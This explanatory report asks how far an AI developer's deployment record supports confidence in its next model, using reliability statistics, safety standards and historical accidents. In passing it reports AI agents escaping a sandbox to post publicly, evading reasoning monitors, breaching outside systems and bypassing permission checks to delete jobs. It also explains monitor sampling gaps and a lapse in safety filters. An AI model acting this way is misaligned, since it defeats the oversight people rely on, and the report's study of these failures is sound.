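# Whether an AI developer's deployment track record supports confidence in its next model

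## What a track record is and what people conclude from it

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, release new models several times a year. Before each release, the company and those who will depend on the model have to judge whether it is safe enough to use. Part of the evidence comes from tests before release, and part comes from the company's earlier models. A developer's deployment track record is what people know about how those earlier models behaved in real use, including how much the public used them, what went wrong, and what anyone noticed. The simplest inference from this record is that people can trust the next model because very many people used the earlier ones and no catastrophe resulted.

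At the TED conference in April 2025, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, why people were leaving the company's safety team. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), Altman replied that views on AI safety differ and added, "I would really point to our track record." He said something like 10% of the world used OpenAI's systems a lot. Anderson objected that the models' power was growing exponentially, so what mattered was whether anyone could shut things down quickly on seeing a danger.

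### Three conclusions from one record

People who cite a good track record seldom say which of three conclusions they want it to support.

- The old models were safe. This is a claim about the past, and it covers only the uses that people actually made of those models.
- The developer's methods produce safe models. This is a claim about a process: how the company trains, tests and monitors what it makes.
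- This particular new model is safe. This is a prediction about a system that the public has not yet used.

Altman's 10% figure is most directly relevant to the safety of the old models. Anderson had asked about departing staff, which is closer to a question about methods, and his objection was about models that did not exist yet. The two men were partly addressing different questions, and much of the wider argument has the same problem.

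Operating evidence is evidence from a system's real use, as opposed to tests or analysis done beforehand. Exposure is the amount of use behind a record, measured in conversations, tasks or hours. In the same interview, Altman said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. That is a lot of exposure, but the number of users is a crude measure of it, because someone who wants a recipe and someone who lets a model run commands on a company's servers each count as one user. The two uses differ in the model's affordances, meaning what it can act on where people use it, such as tools, internet access, credentials and permissions.

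The kind of failure also matters. Users report wrong answers and clumsy refusals every day, and a large record gives a fair idea of how common these are. The absence of severe failures, those that cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, may mean that they are rare or that the conditions for them have not yet arisen.

Half a billion people using one model produce plenty of evidence about that model but fairly little about the developer's methods, because each model is only one trial of those methods. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a related point about safety cases, the structured arguments that engineers use to justify putting a system into service. The paper argues that much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI treats a model as safe to release because the developer could find nothing wrong with it. In aerospace, a system is considered safe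 to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the fact that test aircraft do not crash is only one step in the argument. The paper is criticizing how developers use testing before release, but the same reasoning applies to years of uneventful use. A run of good outcomes is weak support for a developer's methods without some account of why those methods should yield safe models.

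### What makes one model the successor of another

Engineers in other fields have long drawn conclusions from how components performed in the past. Some safety standards accept a "proven in use" argument, which holds that a component can be trusted because it has already worked well in operation. The argument assumes that the component is essentially unchanged and that its new use resembles the old one. With AI models, both assumptions are in doubt at every major release.

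In this report, a successor is the next model from the same developer, however closely the two are related. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 as a successor to GPT and a direct scale-up of it, with parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and training data each increased more than tenfold. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it paired old and new models by role, with gpt-5-main replacing GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking replacing o3. A model that replaces another in a product may have been built very differently.

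Releasing a new language model differs from patching an ordinary program. A programmer who patches software changes certain lines and leaves the rest alone, so colleagues can read the changes and concentrate their tests on the code they affect. A language model's behaviour comes from training, and a newly trained model has new parameters throughout, so nobody can point to a part that stayed the same. Developers also make smaller updates, such as training an existing model a little further, which lie somewhere between a patch and a new model.

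OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how much can change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes changes throughout training, from the composition of the initial data to the grading of the model's later practice. Astra was also the company's first model to reach the level of cyber capability that it classes as Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step, so it could do more damage than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, if it behaved badly. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. However, it was harder to monitor, because it had more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read and could sometimes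 evade them under adversarial testing. Anyone who uses Sol's record as evidence about Astra therefore needs to explain why that record still applies despite each of these changes.

### Who argues from the record

AI developers have cited the scale of their deployments in support of their safety claims since at least May 2024, when OpenAI (2024) said it was proud that its models led the industry in safety and noted that more than a hundred million users relied on its safety teams. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since included a more careful version of the argument in its formal risk reports. Commentators more often use the track record to rebut predictions of disaster than to vouch for a model.

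David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and crypto, wrote in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the post on his blog Marginal Revolution, in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks's evidence was that the leading models were clustering around similar scores and the companies kept overtaking one another, whereas the forecast he was attacking had one model improving itself and leaving the rest behind. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that he allowed this could change. If he was right, successive models may differ by smaller steps than some people feared, which is of some use in extrapolating from one to the next. His argument does not address how any of the models behaved.

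Two months after the alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos began, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that "the world has not ended." He noted that Anthropic had called the model too dangerous to release and was now selling it with some guardrails added. He saw a routine of "scare, hype, release" going back to GPT-2. Marcus distrusts the developers, but he treats the uneventful record as a reason to discount warnings. That record provides little evidence about the model in use, because Anthropic had withheld it from general use for most of those two months.

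The computer scientist Cal Newport comes closer to drawing reassurance directly from a record of use. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote that millions of software developers use AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) every day "with minimal issues". He was arguing that an attack in the summer of 2026 should count against OpenAI's conduct, not against the technology. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, hundreds of OpenAI agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found three cases in 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs in which Claude models had reached other organisations' live systems. Newport blamed the Hugging Face attack on dangerous features that OpenAI had added and restrictions it had removed. If he is right, his reassurance is limited, because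 good behaviour in ordinary use did not carry over to agents with those added features and fewer restrictions. These incidents happened in testing, so they don't belong in a strict record of public use, but an assessor could hardly leave them out.

### Learning from the current system

When Anderson pressed him, Altman argued instead that a company learns to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low. OpenAI had made this argument shortly before, in early 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks, to arrive in one sudden jump. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this account, a developer expecting a sudden jump can only practise for the decisive moment, whereas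 continuous progress lets it make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment.

After two years of offering GPT-3 and other models to outside developers, OpenAI reported that it had learned far more about misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone, and that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

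Learning from deployment and trusting a clean record are different arguments, although people often confuse them. A clean record inspires trust because it shows no failures, whereas learning requires failures, or at least surprises, that someone notices and corrects. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of such learning from the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model was told to post a result only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to isolate it from outside systems, and then submitted the result to a public website. Earlier models had given up at that barrier. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behaviour, so the company paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had seen,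 and then restored limited access.

OpenAI concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. That seems fair if it means releasing narrowly, watching closely and being able to stop. But the experience counts against trusting the next model on its predecessors' record, since the earlier models had behaved well at the barrier partly because they lacked persistence.

How well a developer learns from deployment also depends on how much changes between releases. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He also said that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ significantly from what it had deployed before.

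### The GPT-2 release and the dispute over it

OpenAI's 2025 statement used the company's own history as an illustration, and this drew the sharpest objection. In February 2019 OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write about a page of coherent text. It published only a version with 124 million parameters, saying people might use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the process, explained that the intervals left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. In August OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774-million version could still change its plan to release the largest one.

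OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, partly on the basis of a track record: it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell University had also asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale, and the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 in order of size. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. But a partner institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of its output, which was not enough to rely on alone. OpenAI added that it could not be aware of all threats and that misuse would become more likely as such models improved.

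This was close to the best case for drawing conclusions about new models from old ones. The versions belonged to one family and differed mainly in size, and OpenAI had some measure of the difference.

In 2025, OpenAI described the GPT-2 release as a product of the discontinuous view, which treats present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote that the release had been incremental, with lessons shared at each step, and was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He said that "none of it" had rested on expecting a sudden jump to AGI. In remarks quoted by Nolan, he was more worried about the burden of proof he saw in the new account, under which concerns are alarmist and developers should "just keep shipping" unless there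 is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account. In its February announcement, OpenAI focused on misuse by people, called its decision an experiment that might prove wrong, and did not mention a sudden leap. OpenAI's version has some support too. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that a field hoping to build AGI would need many historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating its own. So rehearsal was one of the aims, but a developer can rehearse for gradual change as well as abrupt change.

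The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, granted that the effect of releasing GPT-2 turned out to be "nothing", but argued that the staged release was the way to find that out while it was still possible to stop. Clark himself, in an essay discussed in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), compared the decision to a trade in financial markets, where a trader can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. On that reading, the uneventful release shows that GPT-2 was not dangerous but leaves open whether a later model would be.

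### How much of the old record carries over

One extreme assumption is that the whole track record carries over to the new model, so every hour of safe use of earlier models counts as an hour of safe use of the new one. Few people would defend this, but inferring directly from the record that the next model will be safe depends on something close to it. The assumption also has the odd consequence that no change to a model, however large, would require new evidence.

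At the other extreme, the record restarts at zero with each new model. Mowshowitz comes close to this view when he warns of phase changes between models, where precautions that used to work stop working. The most serious version of the argument is that a model with harmful aims might behave well until it was able to achieve them. But it would be odd if slightly retraining a familiar model, with the same tools and users, wiped out everything learned from it, or if a developer with years of careful releases had no better record than a newcomer.

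A position between these two gives the track record partial credit, depending on what has changed. Trager's remark about minor changes relies on something similar. So does a less noticed sentence in OpenAI's 2025 statement, which describes insights from earlier models or different training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future systems. Most people on either side could probably agree with that sentence, but it leaves open how useful the old evidence is and which changes should make it less so.

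## Reading the earlier models' record: use, failures and what would have been noticed

An assessor has to find out what happened with the earlier models before deciding how much of their record carries over to a new one. If a developer reports no catastrophes, the value of that report depends on how many opportunities there were for a catastrophe and on whether anyone would have recognised one.

### Defining the failure

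It helps to define failure before looking at the record, because people who already know the outcome can easily choose a definition that excludes the awkward cases. The failure rate also needs a unit. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) lists several for safety-critical software. Failures per hour suit a system that continuously controls something dangerous, whereas failures per demand suit one that acts only in an emergency, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. Aircraft flight controls are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour.

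An AI agent that maintains a company's servers is like the aircraft in this respect. It may spend most of its time reading files, which does little harm, and then delete a database in a few seconds. If failures were counted per hour, the agent would look safer just because it read more slowly.

The type of failure matters as well. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre, and a log that records only "failure" does not distinguish between the two. Salako and Muhammad found that even assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A filter against biological misuse can fail in the same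 two ways, by blocking a student's question about vaccines or by letting through a request for help with a weapon.

The log they recommend has an entry for every decision the monitor makes. Each entry gives the software version, the inputs, the driving conditions and the correct decision, which someone has to judge independently of the monitor's score. In their invented example, 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions include two needless interventions and two missed dangers. An outside assessor of a language model will seldom have a log this good, and may have to ask the developer for one.

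### Counting the relevant use

A use of the model counts as exposure to a failure only if the failure could have happened during that use. Suppose a developer has served a billion chats, and the worry is that an agent with administrator access will destroy a company's data while trying to finish a task. A model with no tools can't do this, however badly it would behave if it had them. If one chat in a million gave the model administrator access, only 1,000 of the billion chats count as exposure.

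Those 1,000 uses also have to resemble future uses. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software's reliability always depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment was, so they could not use the failure rate in one environment to predict the rate in another. An agent's record on tidy software projects may be a poor guide to its behaviour on a hospital's ageing systems.

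The uses should also be independent. If one customer runs nearly the same task 100,000 times, that is closer to repeating one trial than to running 100,000 separate ones.

Even so, Littlewood and Strigini accept that operating very many copies of a product can demonstrate a reliability that nobody could have established beforehand. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Chat assistants have also been used a great deal, and their record is strong evidence about failures that could occur in any ordinary conversation.

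### What a run without failures supports

Suppose that every relevant use has the same unknown probability p of a severe failure, and that the uses are independent. The chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

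The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%.

For the 1,000 agent tasks, the bound is 3 failures per 1,000 tasks. Dividing by all billion chats instead would wrongly give 3 per billion. If customers go on to run a million such tasks, a rate of 3 per 1,000 would mean 3,000 severe failures, and the clean record does not rule that out.

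Littlewood and Strigini approach the same evidence by asking how long the good run is likely to last. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no useful beliefs about that rate. After a time x without failure, the chance of going a further time t without one is

x / (x + t).

If an observer knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. It has about a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Littlewood and Strigini had in mind equipment such as aircraft controls, where regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would already have to have watched a billion failure-free hours, which would take more than 100,000 years on a single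 machine.

The even-chance result is consistent with the 3/n bound, though it may seem much gloomier. A clean run is compatible with failure rates from almost zero up to about 3/n. At a rate of 3/n, the system would have only a 5% chance of completing another run of the same length without a failure, while at a rate near zero it would almost certainly do so. Averaging these chances over the range, with more weight on the rates that make the clean run more likely, gives one half.

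Most people would give a well-engineered system better odds than that, because they know something about how its makers built it. The calculation can include this knowledge as a prior belief about the failure rate. But in one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants even odds of a million hours without failure and is willing to test for only a thousand. The test adds almost nothing, so the assessor has to more or less believe in the million hours before it starts. The case for trusting the system then depends on the reasons for the prior belief, and these need evidence of their own.

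### Failures, near misses and incomplete counts

If the record contains failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises. One failure in n uses raises it from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Overlooking one failure therefore doesn't ruin the estimate, but overlooking most of them does. If people notice only one failure in ten, a record with no known failures supports a bound of about 30/n, ten times the bound that assumes every failure was noticed.

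Severe failures are rare, so an assessor will often learn more from near misses, in which harm was possible but a person, a filter or luck prevented it. Suppose a record contains 20 near misses, each of which had a 1 in 50 chance of ending in severe harm. The chance that none of them did is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so even a system that repeatedly came close to causing severe harm would most likely have a record without any.

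Developers publish some of this material, but seldom in a form that lets anyone calculate a rate. For example, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes some of the cases in which people abused the company's models between December 2025 and August 2026. Such case studies help show how misuse happens, but they can't be used to count failures because the company chose which ones to describe.

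### Whether anyone would have noticed

Detection probability is the chance that a dangerous flaw, if the model had one, would have shown up in the record and been recognised. The higher this probability, the more reassuring it is that no such flaw was found.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous flaw, so the prior chance of a flaw is 10%. If the detection probability is 0.9, the flaw is detected in 90 of those models and the other 10 have clean records. The 900 sound models also have clean records, assuming no false alarms. A model with a clean record is therefore one of 910, of which 10 are flawed, so its chance of having the flaw is about 1%. If the detection probability is only 0.1, 90 flawed models have clean records alongside the 900 sound ones, and the chance is 90 in 990, or about 9%, which is barely below the prior 10%.

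For a detection probability d, the general formula is

chance of a flaw after a silent record = 0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9].

| Detection probability | Chance of the flaw after a silent record (10% before) |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% |

An assessor who finds 0.9 and 0.1 equally plausible should use the average, 0.5. The chance of a flaw is then still more than half of what it was before.

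The probability that a flaw would have been detected is easier to estimate as the chance that the conditions for it arose, multiplied by the chance that somebody then recognised the result. If these are one half and one fifth, the probability of detection is one tenth. More monitoring improves only the chance of recognition. If no customer ever gave the model administrator access, nobody could have observed how it uses that access. If the model deliberately hid its behaviour, the chance of recognition would be lower still.

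Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models. According to a security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one automated monitor checks 25% of potentially impactful actions by the most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. At 0.2%, a behaviour that occurs ten times has about a 2% chance of appearing in the random sample, and it would have to occur about 1,500 times to have a 95% chance. A second stage then removes likely false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms.

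Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice everything it expects to notice, since it found its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests only after events at OpenAI prompted a review. But he also thinks people would probably know if a model misbehaved across a wide range of situations. That seems right, and it means that the chance of detecting a flaw in a given record depends on how often it occurs. Even a small sample will pick up a habit that appears in thousands of tasks, but it will probably miss something that a model does twice a year.

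Sometimes people discover a failure only because it causes visible damage. The same blog describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered neither the agent nor its sub-agents, so the company learned of the problem from the missing jobs. It believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against. If the sub-agent had copied the jobs instead of deleting them, the company might not have noticed.

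Running more tests in simulation does not remove this difficulty. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster computers had made very long test runs feasible, but that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up is trustworthy and whether the check on each result can distinguish a pass from a failure.

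### Eleven months without filters

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that a failure involving the company's blocking classifiers had gone unnoticed for about eleven months. These programs check conversations and stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and give feedback on them.

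About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The firms that supplied the contractors were responsible for vetting them, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of those firms could not have screened out people seeking to build weapons.

The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Anyone who checked the number of alerts from these platforms would have found none, even if contractors had asked dangerous questions. The only way to find out whether they had was to go back to the raw transcripts. Neither The Next Web nor the security blog explains what led Anthropic to discover the gap. In April 2026 an outside tip had alerted the company to a different problem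 on the same platforms, where a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work.

Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, examine everything people typed during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62, along with 30 transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

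That is decent evidence that nothing terrible happened, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged any serious case among the 133 million exchanges, since a person who reads only the flagged transcripts can't find what the model missed. Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could at least raise the detection probability after the event, whereas a developer that had deleted them would have had to rely on the empty log.

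The filters were still off when Anthropic issued its previous risk report in February 2026, and the report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and that it now thinks other, similar problems are more likely to exist. This is the right response to such a discovery. In the worked example, lowering the detection probability from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the chance of a flaw from about 1% to about 5%, even if nobody has found new misbehaviour.

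The 133 million exchanges can't count as exposure for the filters, because the filters were not running. They do provide some evidence about the models without filters, but only when used by contractors who were mostly doing paid work.

### Whose record it is

People usually use a language model as part of a product that also includes filters, monitoring and account checks, so a clean record reflects the whole product rather than the model alone. According to the security blog, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical parameters, but Fable 5 has more extensive blocking classifiers and Mythos 5 is open only to invited users. A year of harmless use of Fable 5 would therefore be weak evidence about Mythos 5, despite their identical parameters.

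When a filter blocks a request, no one sees what the model would have done. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem in driverless cars. If the monitor brakes and the journey ends safely, that does not show the braking was necessary. Investigators have to reconstruct from the logs what would have happened without the braking. An AI developer could do something similar by giving the blocked requests to the unfiltered model in a closed environment and counting how often it complies. Without such a check, an assessor can't tell a well-behaved model from a badly behaved one with a good filter.

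The record is harder to interpret when the developer changes the safeguards while the model is in service. Suppose a model completes a million relevant tasks in a year without a severe failure, and the developer changes the filters every quarter. The full year's record supports an upper bound of 3 severe failures per million tasks. But the current filters were in place for only the last 250,000 tasks, which alone support a bound of 12 per million.

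Such changes are worth making because fixing faults makes a system more reliable. Using test data from a military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini estimated the average time to the next failure after each batch of repairs. This estimate rose from about 289 units of running time at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. But reaching the 130th failure took almost twelve times as much total running time as reaching the 40th, because frequent faults appear first and rare ones take increasingly long to find. So a developer that keeps repairing its safeguards has probably improved them, but the repairs have mostly dealt with common problems, which are seldom the ones that matter most for severe failures.

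A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the system for a long time afterwards. Taken strictly, this would mean restarting the count after every change, which seems excessive for small ones. Adding a filter that can only block more biology requests seems unlikely to make biological misuse more common, so an assessor can reasonably keep the earlier evidence about such misuse. The developer should still have to confirm that each safeguard was running throughout the period it wants to count, since at Anthropic a single flag was enough to switch one off.

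## Listing what has changed since the record was made

A track record describes one system in one kind of use, so an assessor who applies it to a successor has to compare both the systems and their uses. Either can change without the other, since a developer may give a new model to the same customers or the old model to different ones. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) treats both changes as one problem, in which a good record from situation A has to support a claim about situation B.

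The nuclear industry faced this problem before AI developers did. Around 2008, a US company and its partner proposed using their software in new nuclear power reactors, arguing that it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls helping the regulator decide whether to accept that argument. Safety standards have rules for such cases, most of which concern differences between the old use and the new one.

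### What safety standards require

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdown controls. As Salako and colleagues summarise it, the standard accepts proven-in-use evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, so good behaviour does not count if the version or the conditions were even slightly different.

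IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) has detailed rules for reused software at the lower two of its four safety levels. They require the hardware and the pattern of demands on the software to be the same in the new use as in the old. The developer also has to document every combination of inputs, order of execution and timing that the claim covers, and show that these occurred in the old use with the same relative frequency as they will in the new one.

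A controller that reads a few sensors might meet these conditions, but a language model can't, because its users can type anything and most long prompts occur only once. Ladkin (2015) raises the same difficulty about operating systems in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. The exact sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown has probably happened only once, so he can't see how anyone would show that future use will match it.

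Other guidance allows more difference between the old and new conditions. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* reproduces IEC advice from 2005 that the old conditions need only be "sufficiently close" to the new ones. If they differ at all, the developer has to show by analysis and testing that hidden design faults are still unlikely enough. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls for a "clearly comparable" application and records of hours in use, dangerous failures and software revisions. The wording of the rules may soon change, since voting closed on 13 November 2026 on a new edition of the part that explains proven in use. IEC (2026) says this edition has new wording and examples.

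ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles*), which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, makes the analysis of changes a separate step. Its clause on proven-in-use arguments covers modifications to the component before it covers field data. A worked example in ISO (2012) also puts the analysis of changes before the target failure rates. This order is sensible because an assessor who has already counted a billion hours of operation may be reluctant to find a reason why they don't apply.

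ISO 26262 also has a rule for vehicle systems that were on the market before the standard existed. Under the first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), a manufacturer who altered such a system had to apply the standard only to the alterations. Under the current edition, the manufacturer must tailor the safety work to the alteration. To apply either rule, engineers have to be able to tell which parts of the system were altered.

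The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tolerates larger differences in medical devices. Under its substantial equivalence test, a manufacturer compares a new device with one already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the difference doesn't raise different questions of safety or effectiveness and the manufacturer provides data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.

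The older device therefore serves mainly as a benchmark, and its years of use do not replace data on the new technology. The test has a weakness that matters for AI developers, who release models in long series. If each device only has to resemble the one before it, the tenth may differ greatly from the first without anyone comparing the two.

### Whether the strict rule wastes evidence

Salako and colleagues write that one could reasonably call the demand for identical systems and conditions "too Draconian". A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but this is rare. The old evidence usually becomes only a little less relevant, though it is hard to say how much less. They find discarding this evidence most troubling for systems that need extremely high reliability, because evidence about those is already scarce.

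A textbook chapter on safety-critical software, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, takes the opposite view. It firmly rejects the idea that an assessor could relax the conditions somewhat and accept somewhat lower confidence. Software contains many points where a tiny difference in input sends it down a different path, so a slightly different use can lead to completely different behaviour.

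Ladkin gives the example of critical software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of input values switches on. The software's developers know the combination, but an engineer who reuses the software may not. If that combination occasionally occurs in the new use, the software will occasionally fail, even if every other input matches the old record exactly.

The two positions are less opposed than they look, because Salako and colleagues address how often small changes do serious harm, while Ladkin's example shows that a small change can do serious harm. An assessor who wants a probability can give the old record some credit, using existing methods to calculate a discount, but one who wants a guarantee can't give it any. In either case, asking what a change makes newly possible is more useful than asking how big it is, as two well-known accidents show.

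### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. An inquiry board traced the accident to software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4. The software ran in two identical units, one of them a backup, that measured the rocket's motion.

Part of the software aligned these units before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight, which allowed a quick restart if someone halted the countdown late. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but its engineers left it in, apparently because they thought it unwise to change software that worked. Ariane 5 flew a different path and built up horizontal speed about five times as fast, so a number that depended on this speed grew much larger than it had on Ariane 4. The software had to convert that number to a format that can't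 hold anything above 32,767, and the conversion failed.

Engineers had found seven conversions at risk of this kind of error, protected four, and left three unprotected to save computing time. They reasoned that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep those three values in range, but they had not checked this against Ariane 5's flight path. In flight, the backup unit shut down, and the active unit, running the same software, shut down less than a tenth of a second later. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit. The rocket turned so sharply that the force of the air tore off its boosters, which set off the self-destruct system.

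According to Loebl's notes, the software performed exactly as specified. The Ariane 4 record was also accurate, but it covered only the values that Ariane 4 flights had produced, so a hundred more successful flights would not have revealed the problem. Simulating the new flight path with the real units would have revealed it, but the project used substitutes in its main simulations, partly because it regarded the real units as already qualified by their good record.

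### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it delivered massive overdoses to six patients, and at least three died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found that some of its software came from the company's earlier machines.

One of these, the Therac-20, also had hardware interlocks, independent circuits and mechanical devices that blocked the beam if the machine was in an unsafe state. AECL left most of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors, on the assumption that testing and use in the field had already reduced them. The FDA then cleared the machine as equivalent to earlier devices.

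The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. It produced X-rays by firing an electron beam at a metal target, and this beam was about a hundred times as strong as the one used for electron treatment. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within a few seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software registered only part of the correction. The machine moved the target out of the way but fired the beam at X-ray strength, and the patient later died.

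After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same software fault in the older Therac-20. Students often typed unusual sequences of commands, and the machine would blow a fuse. Its hardware interlocks had prevented any overdose, so the staff had regarded the blown fuses as a nuisance. The Therac-20's clean record reflected the software and the interlocks together, but the Therac-25 reused only the software.

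Ladkin insists that an operating record must include failures masked by other events. On the Therac-20, these would have been the blown fuses, and someone would have had to ask what caused them.

### Five kinds of change in an AI model

A new AI model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways at once. An assessor can sort the differences into capability, training data and methods, affordances, users and uses, and safeguards. Each kind of difference weakens a different part of the old record as evidence about the new model.

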